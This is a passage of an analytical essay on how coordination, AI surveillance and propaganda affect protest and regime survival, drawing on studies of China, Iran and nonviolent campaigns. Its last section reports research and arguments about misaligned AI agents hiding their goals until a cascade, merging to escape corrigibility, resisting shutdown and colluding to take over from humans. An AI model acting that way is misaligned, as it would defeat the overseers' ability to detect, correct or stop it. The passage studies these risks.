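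Even after the arrests, the other 71 opponents could all use a conditional commitment to bind themselves to march on the same day, because none of them needs a crowd of more than 40. The police would have to discover that plan before noon. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government might then be able to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so, and break up groups of opponents while they were still small.

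A cruder version of this has already happened. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how depositors in the Chinese province of Henan tried to protest in 2022 after a corruption scandal at rural banks. At the time, a colour-coded health code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red, which kept them from reaching the protest.

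The best-known statistical study is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. Unrest in an area led its government to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest there. These results, which cover local unrest in the years before chatbots, support the claim that surveillance can stop small protests. But a country with fewer small protests may still be at risk of a large one soon.

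More recent AI may add less than this suggests, at least in China. Pan told Truex that before large language models existed, the country had pervasive cameras and was detaining people preemptively, partly by old-fashioned methods. The models might make this work more efficient, but they also produce a great deal of new text for the authorities to sort through. Pan does not know which effect will be larger.

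### Ten thousand false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no system can pick out a country's few dangerous opponents without also picking out many harmless people. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten threats, but it will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

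If the police demand stronger evidence before they act, they will miss more real opponents, but if they accept weaker evidence, they will arrest more innocent people and make new enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it because real threats are so rare.

Greater accuracy or repeated testing could reduce the number of false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats. If the police instead retested the 10,000, a second test with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes would leave 100 innocent people on the list, and a third would leave one. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since whatever made someone look suspicious the first time may do so again. Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect human checking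 to slow the system down, because analysts cannot keep up with the alerts. AI agents that could investigate 10,000 people as carefully as a police officer would remove much of that delay.

More accurate software helps less against people who learn what it looks for and change their behaviour. They can leave their phones at home or invent new slang, and a model trained on last month's behaviour then has to be retrained. Local officials also distort the data. They may hide signs of trouble if their superiors demand stability, or invent them if their superiors demand vigilance.

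Censorship can weaken the censors' own tools. Roberts described an argument by the researcher Eddie Yang that a model learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, but frightened people write very few such posts. In a crisis, people suddenly write what they had been holding back, and the model fails to recognise it. If Yang is right, the system works worst when a cascade is starting.

The dilemma would still matter little to a ruler who could tolerate the false alarms. Pan's research suggests that Chinese officials will accept many of them, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing a real threat. Pan thinks a backlash comes only when repression disrupts the lives of a large part of the population. The 10,000 false alarms in the example affect 1% of people, and the other 99% may mainly notice less street crime. Roberts added that a more accurate system might produce less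 backlash and so become stronger.

China's covid restrictions did affect enough people to set off protests in several cities in November 2022. By then, local officials had been using the health codes to help enforce lockdowns for nearly three years. Some demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a failure of automated control, but the government also recovered successfully, because it stayed in power after giving up the policy.

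Surveillance may not need to be accurate if people are afraid of it. A citizen who believes a camera will identify every marcher wants a larger crowd to hide in, whether or not the camera works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never knew whether the guard was watching. They consider the bluff fragile. Fear increases preference falsification, so the ruler may not notice how many citizens have become opponents. If the system then fails in public, everybody's threshold can fall at once. A ten-point fall in thresholds left the example country one protester short of a revolt.

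### What citizens believe about the government's strength

The argument so far has assumed that citizens know how many others must join them. In reality they must also guess how strong the government is, and a ruler can try to influence that guess. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011, final version 2013), by the economist Chris Edmond, works out when such attempts succeed.

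In the model, a regime falls if the share of citizens who rebel is larger than its strength, θ. A regime with θ = 0.6 falls if more than 60% rebel. The ruler knows θ and the citizens do not. They learn about it from media outlets, and the ruler can secretly pay to make the outlets exaggerate by an amount a. Each citizen i therefore receives the signal

x_i = θ + a + ε_i,

where ε_i is that citizen's own error in reading the news. With more outlets the errors average out, so each citizen has a more precise idea of what the media as a whole are reporting. A citizen rebels if the chance of success seems to be at least p.

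If the ruler could not manipulate the news, every regime with strength θ below 1 − p would fall, however many outlets there were. With p = 0.25, for example, the threshold would be 0.75. When the ruler can manipulate the news, this threshold drops towards zero as citizens' signals become more precise, so even a regime with θ = 0.05 survives once the signals are precise enough.

More news can help the ruler because it brings citizens' beliefs closer together. When almost everyone has nearly the same estimate of the government's strength, a small exaggeration by the ruler can move nearly all of them from rebelling to staying home. Citizens know that rulers exaggerate, but they don't know how much to correct for it because some rulers exaggerate more than others.

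More information does not always help the ruler. If citizens learn very little, exaggeration may change too few minds to be worth its cost. When each further exaggeration costs more than the last, it can even backfire, leaving the ruler worse off than if they could promise not to manipulate anything. Where people demand good odds before they rebel (p above 0.5), additional outlets can weaken the ruler at first and help the ruler only once there are many.

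The outcome also depends on how easily the ruler can influence the outlets. When information is plentiful enough for extra outlets to help the ruler, more reliable outlets weaken the ruler. In the version of the model where each further step of exaggeration is equally hard for the ruler, a 10% increase in reliability has twice the effect of a 10% increase in quantity, in the opposite direction, so the ruler ends up weaker if both rise by 10%. Edmond associates this case with social media and contrasts it with radio in Nazi Germany, where the government controlled the broadcasts and subsidised cheap sets. By 1939, 70% of German households had a set.

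AI chatbots could resemble either. Roberts told Truex that people are again getting their information from a few central sources, as they did when there were only a few television channels. China blocks ChatGPT and requires the models on its domestic market to censor themselves. Pan asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. If citizens get more of their news from a censored chatbot, the quantity of information rises while its reliability falls, and in Edmond's model both changes help the ruler. But Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and Pan notes that users can then remove some of the political restrictions.

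Amodei expects AI propaganda to be much more effective. He thinks personal agents that had known their users for years might be able to talk most of them into almost any ideology. Roberts and Pan are less worried. Roberts said that research on messages tailored to individuals had not found large effects so far, and Pan doubts that the persuasion seen in experiments would persist when many sources compete for attention.

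A ruler can also try to discourage rebels openly. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, studied policies a government adopts to make attacking it less appealing. When citizens have rather imprecise private information, signalling through such policies helps strong governments and harms weak ones.

In Edmond's model, if citizens could share everything they knew and act as one, they could work out how much the ruler was exaggerating. They would then overthrow every regime with θ below 1, including many that would have survived with no manipulation. The opposition's agents would bring citizens closer to this position if they pooled their owners' observations before arranging a march, provided that the ruler could not feed the agents false reports.

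### When promises are no longer enough

Arrests, propaganda and armed drones can all make people want a larger crowd before they join a march. The table shows what happens to the example population if repression raises every nonzero threshold by the same amount.

| Rise in thresholds | Smallest turnout that leads to a march of 80 | Largest march that conditional commitments can produce |
|---|---|---|
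| None | 20 | 80 |
| 10 points | 40 | 80 |
| 20 points | 50 | 80 |
| 30 points | 70 | 80 |
| 40 points | 80 | 80 |
| 50 points | None | 2 |

A spontaneous revolt becomes much less likely long before an arranged one becomes impossible. After a rise of 40 points, the most cautious marchers need a turnout of 80, so the equilibrium at 80 still exists. But if one person stayed home, turnout would fall from 79 to 60, then to 30, and finally to 2. A crowd could not grow to 80 step by step, so people could reach that number only by arranging in advance that all of them would come.

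After a rise of 50 points, the equilibrium at 80 no longer exists. Commitment software would now have to remove the 20 people who need a turnout of 90, as well as the 20 who never join. The remaining 60 are too few for the 51 who need 70 or 80, so it would have to remove them too. Of the nine left, seven need 60, so only the two regular protesters stay on the list. Faster messages or stronger contracts cannot help, because no larger group exists whose members would all be satisfied with its size.

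Coordination alone may not topple a regime, because a ruler who can frighten people enough does not have to stop them from communicating. This argument assumes that repression raises everyone's threshold, meaning the size of the crowd they would need before joining a march. But some people respond to repression with anger and become willing to march in a smaller crowd, so a crackdown can start the cascade of protest it was meant to prevent.

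### Iran in January 2026

Iran's recent protests included both responses. They began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. Researchers quoted in the British government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) counted 31 protests on 31 December, 56 the next day and 70 the day after. Several funerals for protesters turned into new protests. The movement reached about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, which made it the largest in Iran since 1979.

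The protests peaked on 8 January. The authorities cut off the internet and telephone lines that day, and security forces fired on the crowds. Observers recorded far fewer protests between 11 and 13 January, and only one from then until 28 January. The blackout must have hidden some protests, but according to the bulletin, the crackdown succeeded.

Nobody knows how many people died. On 21 January the government announced a total of 3,117. Iran Human Rights had already documented at least 3,428 killings and believed the real number was much higher (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). The Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating 17,091 more. The New Arab later reported that the agency had verified 6,872 deaths and had 11,280 cases under review.

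Broader estimates are higher still. The British bulletin gives a range of about 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Amnesty International has said only that thousands died. The government responsible for the crackdown gave the lowest total. The highest estimates are well above the number of deaths anyone has been able to verify.

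Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that independent UN-appointed experts found that Iranian security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children. The authorities also arbitrarily detained tens of thousands and executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests. The experts concluded that many of these acts were crimes against humanity.

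Surveillance had not prevented the uprising. After protests in 2022, the government had installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived in January because of extreme violence rather than technology. No one can say how long the violence alone would have kept people at home, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February.

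Iran is therefore strong evidence that a government can defeat an opposition that has already filled the streets, but it does little to show that a government needs machines to do so. Amodei might have expected many people to refuse the orders Iran's human enforcers were given, yet enough of them obeyed to defeat the opposition. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention foreign Shia militias, whose members presumably had fewer friends and relatives in the crowd than Iranian soldiers did. Obedient machines would make more difference to a ruler who could not rely on enforcers like these.

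## The view that slow communication was never the main obstacle

Iran's protesters had little trouble finding one another, but they lost because enough of the security forces stayed obedient. On the third view, most failed revolts fail for similar reasons. Faster messages don't give a regime's opponents the things they usually lack: an organisation that can make decisions, factions that trust one another, the stamina to continue for years, and sympathisers inside the government.

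### What the tedious work was for

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017), in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, compares the internet to the Sherpas who help inexperienced climbers up Mount Everest. The Sherpas carry the oxygen, lay out ropes and ladders, and cook, so the climbers can reach the summit if nothing goes wrong. In a sudden storm, though, the climbers need skills they could only have learned on earlier climbs.

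Protest movements used to prepare through months of dull organising. Tufekci told WNYC Studios' *The Power of a Protest* that the 1963 March on Washington came after ten years of movement building and took six months of intense planning. The first Women's March, in 2017, went from a Facebook post to a large national protest in a few months. The older method was slow, but it taught people to make decisions together and to keep working together when something went wrong. Between 1955 and 1964, the American civil rights movement could move from a bus boycott to sit-ins and then to freedom rides.

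Many of the movements Tufekci studied after 2011 began with a spectacular protest and then could not change tactics, a problem she calls "tactical freeze". Nobody had the authority to negotiate or to call off a tactic that had stopped working, and the members had never had to make such decisions before.

The technology may not be the only cause of the freeze. Most of these movements were left-wing and antiauthoritarian, and they distrusted leaders and elections on principle. Tufekci attributes the freeze to both the politics and the tools, and a movement that wanted leaders might use the same tools without freezing. Tufekci also refuses to call these movements failures, because a large march now often comes at the start of a movement rather than after years of preparation.

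### What a ruler can infer from a crowd

A ruler who sees a march wants to know what else the marchers could do. Tufekci compares this to a lion watching a gazelle jump high. A gazelle that can do that can probably also run fast, so the lion does better to chase another. But if a gazelle could attach springs to its hooves, a high jump would reveal little about its speed.

Suppose there are 100 opposition movements. Twenty are strong, meaning they could follow a march with a general strike, and 80 are weak. The table compares two periods, one when filling the main square takes months of work and one when AI agents make it easy.

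| | Strong movements that fill the square | Weak movements that fill the square | Chance that a movement with a full square is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to organise | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% |
| Easy to organise | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 33% |

If conceding would harm the ruler half as much as defying a strong movement, the ruler should concede when the chance of facing one is above 50%. The same crowd therefore wins concessions when marches are hard to organise but not when they are easy, because it then raises the ruler's estimate only from 20% to 33%. When marches are easy, an empty square becomes stronger evidence that the opposition is weak, because every strong movement can fill one. Strong movements also gain a reason to do something that weak ones cannot copy, such as going on strike.

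Tufekci has applied this reasoning to AI. In a talk reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), she gave the example of job applications. The time needed to write one used to filter out people who were not serious, but software can now mass-produce tailored cover letters, and employers can use software to screen them.

However, even if agents saved the organisers of a march six months of work, each marcher would still risk arrest. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), an interview by the economist Paul Krugman, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth describes a protest by about 175 people in Gillette, Wyoming, in a county that voted overwhelmingly for Donald Trump. Counter-protesters shouted "Heil Hitler" at them in June 2025, and the protesters came out again in October. Chenoweth thinks such a protest may have different effects from a larger one in a friendlier place. Under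 a violent dictatorship, a crowd that agents had assembled overnight would still be good evidence that its members were brave, even if it revealed little about how well they could organise.

Even as evidence of courage, a march would be weaker if the marchers had made conditional commitments. With the original thresholds, a march of 80 in the example population would recover even if the police frightened away all but 20 people for a day. After a 40-point rise in thresholds, promises could still assemble the same 80, but a single absence would unravel the march. The two crowds would look the same to the ruler. If the ruler had watched the crowd grow from 20 to 80 over several weeks, he would know it was the sturdier one, because the other could not have grown that way. When a crowd forms instantly, the ruler lacks that information and has more reason to arrest a few people and see who comes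 back.

Besides being a signal, a crowd that blocks the middle of the capital harms the ruler directly, no matter how it was organized.

### The people a ruler depends on

Scholars of nonviolent resistance use the term "pillars of support" for the groups that keep a ruler in power, including soldiers, police, civil servants, business owners and state media. Erica Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, illustrates the idea with the fall of Slobodan Milošević, who tried to steal an election in Serbia in 2000. When commanders ordered the police to fire on unarmed demonstrators, the police pretended not to hear. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nobody was carrying it out, and realised they had won.

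Other rulers have studied such cases. According to Chenoweth, they now teach recruits that protesters who put flowers in gun barrels are working for foreign enemies. These rulers also pay their inner circle in advance, purge anyone who seems disloyal, and divide the security forces so that a defection in one part does not spread to the rest.

The third view is weaker here than it may seem, because defection is also partly a coordination problem. The palace guards in the previous section were each waiting for other guards to refuse orders, and faster private messages might help them. The view holds only if officers have reasons to stay loyal even when they know what their colleagues think.

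Officers may not defect because there is nobody to defect to. They will want a promise that they won't be prosecuted, and a crowd without leaders cannot give one. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) write in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that decentralised movements are quicker to mobilise and harder to repress fully, but may struggle to make credible commitments in negotiations. The research institute IGCC adds that members of protest coalitions often disagree about what should replace the government, which can let a better organised group such as the army take power.

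Speed can still help people who are already organised. When South Korea's president declared martial law in the middle of the night, trade unions that had existed for years called their members to parliament within hours, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Chenoweth told Krugman that this convinced the generals and others around the president that the plan would not work.

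### Why campaigns succeed less often

The main statistical evidence for the third view comes from *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020), which covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. A campaign counts as a success if it caused its goal to be achieved within a year of its peak. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

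The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65% in the 1990s, then fell below 34% in the 2010s. Chenoweth and Cebul count 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, or 46%, which combines the high rate of the 1990s with the low rate of the 2010s. In October 2025 Chenoweth told Krugman that autocratic governments were still winning more often than they used to, and that a forthcoming book would examine the current decade.

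In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to changes in the campaigns themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Movements relied too much on marches and too little on strikes, and digital organising brought people out before anyone had built an organisation that could plan or negotiate. More than half of the campaigns also had a violent fringe, compared with 30 to 35% in earlier decades. Chenoweth considered three explanations outside the movements: more entrenched regimes, governments that had learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, and an American retreat from promoting democracy. Only the second seemed to have much support.

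Chenoweth has since given more weight to what governments have learned. The Chenoweth talk of April 2025 notes that armed rebellions and movements for limited reforms have also become less successful. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. Organising too quickly does not usually explain why guerrillas lose, so a decline across all these groups suggests that governments have become better at defeating opponents in general. Lethal violence against nonviolent campaigns has also become more common, rising from 80% of campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to 92% of those since 2007, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017). This evidence supports the view that rulers are becoming harder to remove at least as well as it supports Tufekci's argument.

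The smaller crowds are also hard to explain if technology simply made it easier to turn out, since that should have produced larger crowds. One possible explanation is that technology made campaigns easier to start. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the previous decade. If many of the extra campaigns were weak ones that nobody would have attempted before, the average size and the success rate would both fall even though no individual movement had become weaker. Rulers could still lose power more often. For example, 40% of 60 campaigns is 24 successes, while a third of 96 is 32. These are not actual totals, because some of the 96 campaigns were still under way when the data ended.

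The data themselves are in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the earlier book by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that made the case for nonviolence, and found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude there is no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Their criticism concerns that comparison rather than the recent decline, but it is a reason to be careful with causal claims drawn from such data.

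### What the 3.5% figure means

Chenoweth is best known for observing that no campaign in the original data, which ended in 2006, failed after its peak participation reached 3.5% of the population. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people. Activists often treat the 3.5% figure as a target.

The 3.5% figure describes how large campaigns were at their peak and is not a tipping point. In the example population, four protesters would exceed 3.5%, but turnout would fall back to two the next day.

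*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency rather than a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never mobilized 3.5% of the population. Bahrain's movement of 2011–14 mobilized more than 6% and still failed. Chenoweth told Krugman that Saudi Arabia had sent troops to Bahrain so that the Bahraini monarchy would not have to risk defections among its own troops.

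None of the successful campaigns seems to have aimed for 3.5% of the population. They reached it after years of building alliances and persuading people inside the regime, and the marchers probably had many more sympathisers who stayed home. If AI agents brought 3.5% of a country into the streets tomorrow without that work, the turnout would be a weaker sign that the campaign would succeed.

### Could agents do the organising?

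The obvious reply to Tufekci is that AI agents could do more than gather a crowd. They could also handle the logistics, draft the demands, work out a compromise between factions and plan a strike before the march ended. A movement with such agents would be stronger, so a ruler would be right to take its crowds seriously even when they formed quickly.

Some of this work would be easier to hand over to agents than the rest. An agent can book buses as well as a volunteer can. But if an agent negotiates a compromise, the losing faction still has to accept it, and people may be less willing to accept a deal they had no part in making. A movement that relies on online agents for its plans and contacts could also lose access to both in an internet shutdown like Iran's, when its members most need to know what to do.

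In December 2025, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab brought together about two dozen activists, technologists and scholars to discuss how democracy movements should use AI. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), the workshop report, describes broad agreement that movements should start adapting now because their opponents already use the technology. Participants also broadly agreed that people should remain responsible for strategy and values while AI does well-defined tasks such as cleaning data, drafting and outreach, and that movements need a shared code of ethics.

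The participants were less sure whether AI would strengthen or weaken the relationships that movements depend on. Automating menial tasks might free organisers to spend more time with their communities. But newcomers may become skilled organisers by doing those tasks, so automating them could leave a movement with fewer experienced people. Tufekci makes a very similar argument about the March on Washington. The participants also differed over how much influence AI should have on strategy, and the report weighs the speed of letting activists experiment freely against the benefits of developing specialised tools more deliberately. It warns against generalising from early adopters, particularly in the United States.

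There is some evidence that AI can do parts of the work. Organisers at the workshop had used chatbots that tailored appeals to each person and followed up to make sure people did what they had planned. The organisers were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. Chenoweth also describes a group that used an algorithm to search video from Russian polling stations in 2018 and found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. Searching the video by hand would have taken far too long. Gladstein also describes dissidents using AI to finish projects in hours instead of weeks.

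None of these examples involves agents settling a dispute between factions, persuading an officer to defect or holding a movement together after a crackdown. Chenoweth and Cebul note that Nepal's young protesters chose an interim government on the chat platform Discord, but the protesters made that decision themselves rather than leaving it to agents. The workshop's participants found that some of what they had believed a year earlier about AI's abilities was already out of date, so their doubts about its role in strategy may soon be out of date too. When the report was published in April 2026, Chenoweth and colleagues were still planning a rigorous test, for that autumn and winter, of whether AI tools help movements achieve their goals.

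## The view that the order most at risk is human control of AI

On the first three views, machines work for citizens, officers or rulers, but on the fourth, AI systems are themselves the population with thresholds. "Regime" is used here in a broader sense, for the humans who direct these systems, including the developers who train them, the companies and officials who give them tasks, and whoever can retrain them or switch them off. AI systems mostly do as this regime asks, but people who hold the fourth view think that may be no better a sign of loyalty than the Shah's apparent security was in 1977.

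### Fifteen agents out of a hundred

*Model and figures for "Would We See It Coming?"* (Sophia Hatz, 2026) applies Kuran's theory of preference falsification to AI agents in a small simulation. An AI agent is misaligned if it has goals that the people it works for would not want it to have. In the simulated population of 100 agents, 15 are privately misaligned but behave well, and the other 85 are aligned. Each misaligned agent reveals itself only when the number of agents that appear to have already done so reaches its threshold. Someone who monitors only behaviour measures a misalignment rate of zero, when the true rate is 15%.

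In round 8, the program adds two to the number of agents that appear to have revealed themselves, which sets off a cascade. The observed rate of misalignment rises along an S-shaped curve, because few agents have very low thresholds, most are in the middle, and a few hold out to the end. Within a few more rounds, it approaches the true rate. More agents have become willing to show their misalignment, but none has become more misaligned.

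The thresholds are slightly blurred. If an agent with threshold t sees a count of v, the probability that it reveals itself in that round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − t)/τ)),

where τ sets the amount of blur. Hatz uses τ = 3 here, so an agent with a threshold of 9 has a 9% chance of revealing itself when it sees two others, 50% when it sees nine and 91% when it sees sixteen.

Some of the result comes from how Hatz set up the model. By the formula, the same agent would have about a 5% chance per round of revealing itself even if it saw nobody else, so 15 such agents would hardly ever all stay quiet for eight rounds. They stay quiet in the model because the program prevents any agent from acting before the spark. After the spark, every misaligned agent always has some chance of acting, and an agent that has revealed itself stays revealed, so all 15 eventually reveal themselves. The protest in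 the example population shrank from 19 to 2, but the number of revealed agents here can't fall. The model therefore describes how a cascade would unfold once it had begun, but can't be used to estimate how likely one is to begin.

The size of the minority matters too. Hatz caps the thresholds at 16, because the 15 agents and the spark could never produce a much larger count. Fifteen agents that each needed to see 40 others would in practice never speak up. But agents may count only those they work with. Five misaligned agents in a team of ten are half the team, even if they are only 5% of the whole population.

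### How much warning the overseers would get

Hatz next leaves out the well-behaved agents and looks at 100 misaligned ones, measuring the warning window, which is the number of rounds between 5% of them having revealed themselves and 95% having done so. The mechanism is easier to see in a simplified version with sharp thresholds, where a spark equivalent to ten agents starts the cascade.

| Thresholds of the 100 agents | Window if news takes one round to spread | Window if news takes five rounds |
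|---|---|---|
| Ten at each of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 | 9 rounds | 45 rounds |
| Fifty at 10, fifty at 60 | 1 round | 5 rounds |
| All at 10 | 0 rounds | 0 rounds |

When all the agents are alike, whatever triggers one triggers all of them at once, so the S-curve becomes a step and there is no early stage to catch. Faster news shortens the warning time for a mixed population, from 45 rounds to 9 in the first row, but cannot eliminate it, because the agents that need to see 50 others act still have to wait for the agents that need to see 40.

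In Hatz's own version, agents learn the count gradually. Each round, an agent's estimate o moves part of the way towards the true count v:

new o = o + γ(v − o).

If γ is 0.15 and the true count jumps from 0 to 20, agents' estimate is 3 after one round and does not pass 10 until the fifth. When γ is 1, agents see the true count at once. In Hatz's runs, the window shrank from around a hundred rounds at the slowest setting to a handful at the fastest. Identical agents revealed themselves at almost the same time. If the spark equals their shared threshold and they observe the count immediately, then under the formula about half of them act in the first round and the rest in the next.

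Faster rounds help the agents only if the overseers do not speed up as much, as with a street protest and a crackdown. An overseer who saw each revelation as soon as the agents did could act against the first few. Preventing the agents from seeing one another's revelations instead would be hard, because agents that share or check one another's work need to see what the others are doing.

The floor also depends on the agents learning about one another only by watching who has already acted. If they could make conditional commitments, like the 80 citizens who agreed to meet at noon, all ten groups in the first row could move in the same round, and their diversity would not delay them.

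This argument assumes that AI agents have private preferences, hide them, and watch for signs that other agents are revealing theirs. Hatz stresses that no empirical evidence supports this assumption. The simulations illustrate the idea but are not evidence about real agents. Experimenters have caught individual models feigning compliance, but a model that deceives its tester isn't necessarily waiting for other models to reveal their preferences.

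### Merging instead of bargaining

People were worrying about coordination among AIs long before there were agents to simulate. In a mailing-list message called *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other side knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and employees serve the owners. Dai thought two AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could build a third AI to pursue both their aims.

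Suppose each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The successor could maximise a weighted average,

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B,

with w depending on the two sides' bargaining power. Once both had handed over their resources, there would be no promise left for either to break. Two human rivals can't do this, because neither can rewrite what they want.

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, replied to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. In this analogy, retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect property rights, and they are safest if the neighbours rely on the same laws among themselves. Dai objected that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace with one another, so they would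 have no reason to keep the laws that protected humans.

Dai also draws a conclusion about corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, because the merged system would have to both accept and resist being shut down. If merging is a big advantage, the AIs that humans can still control will lose business, or wars, to those they can't, and human control could disappear without any cascade.

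This view is least convincing as a description of present systems. A neural network has no separate file containing its utility function, and two networks that wanted to merge would have to agree on w, the relative weight of their goals, and then prove that they had hidden nothing. A program that can copy itself elsewhere may also be able to break a deal and disappear more easily than a person could.

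In a follow-up that same year, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai suggested a route that doesn't need utility functions. One AI system could run a much larger part of the economy than any company does now, because its copies would not have the conflicts of interest that make big companies hard to manage. The copies might all be loyal to one person. A human would then still be in control, but most of humanity would not, and the danger would be the one in the second view, that a ruler no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

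### Failing together without a plot

AI systems might also turn on their overseers together without agreeing to do so. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping what scores well. He argues that a system that wants influence for itself will score well, since good scores are how it gains influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they reward systems for seeming nice.

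Such systems would at first be useful, though now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or an automated law-enforcement system might resist being switched off. People would fix each problem as it arose. If they did this well, they might never have a medium-sized disaster to warn them of a much larger one.

Eventually, Christiano argues, society would depend on so many of these systems that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many of them stopped behaving as intended at about the same time. From then on, the systems may have more to gain from influence after a catastrophe than from good standing before it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might trigger the failure. A few systems would go wrong, and the disruption would expose others to conditions they weren't trained for, making them go wrong too. Military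 leaders might give orders that the systems don't carry out.

This looks like a threshold cascade, but each system could be watching whether humans can still put things right, rather than how many other systems have acted. If they all judge this the same way, they would all act at once, as Hatz's identical agents do, without sending any messages that could be intercepted.

One objection is that the most influential AI systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police the others. Every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but that does not make such coups likely. But many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period of the early twentieth century without agreeing to, each for his own reasons once the central government was weak. The warlord comparison supports Christiano's view only if AI systems would gain more from disorder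 than from the positions they already held, and his essay gives few details about those positions.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, in reply, imagined humans losing control in only some places, with AI systems and their robot armies taking over the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human command.

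In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano pointed out that people who wanted to undo the changes would need somebody to carry out the undoing. By then AIs would be doing nearly all the work and would not want to help, and together they could easily stop the humans who tried. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* adds that humans may not understand what they would be undoing, because AI systems would have seen far more data about their own fields than any person. Even the job of learning a field well enough to deploy AI in it could go to machines. In the second view, the palace guard became safe for the ruler once machines held more than half the posts. If the machines themselves might refuse orders, that majority puts the ruler at risk.

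### Would rival AIs leave humans out of the deal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, does not think people could protect themselves by having many AIs with different owners and goals keep each other in check. He argues that if twenty systems far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, they would find a way to do it, and that humans could not join the agreement because they could not reliably predict what the systems would do.

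AIs with conflicting goals could still cooperate against humans. Suppose two AIs each want control of everything. If humans switch both off, each gets nothing. If the AIs get rid of the humans and toss a coin for control, each has an even chance of getting everything, so both prefer the coin toss. It would lose its appeal only if the other's victory were exactly as bad for each AI as its own would be good, and few pairs of goals are opposed that perfectly. European empires, for example, fought one another for centuries and still divided up most of Africa by negotiation.

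But this shows only that the AIs have something to gain from a deal, and doesn't explain why humans should be the victims. Suppose two AIs each hold 40% of the world's resources and humans hold 20%, and any two parties can combine to take the third's share and split it equally. An AI gains 10 percentage points by joining the other AI against the humans, but 20 by joining the humans against the other AI. It would need some further reason to choose the smaller gain. Humans may be too weak to help much in the fight, or the AI may trust a partner whose code it can inspect more than a government that could change its mind at the next election. Both reasons are plausible for systems much more capable than people, but neither is obvious for systems that are roughly our equals.

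### Hanson's doubts

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge and so defeat the checks of competition. He expects AI to develop more or less as energy and transport did, with many suppliers selling similarly able systems that improve gradually. People mostly hurt one another through familiar roles, such as landlord, employer or army, and competition from others in the same roles limits the harm. AIs that took over these roles would have AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers.

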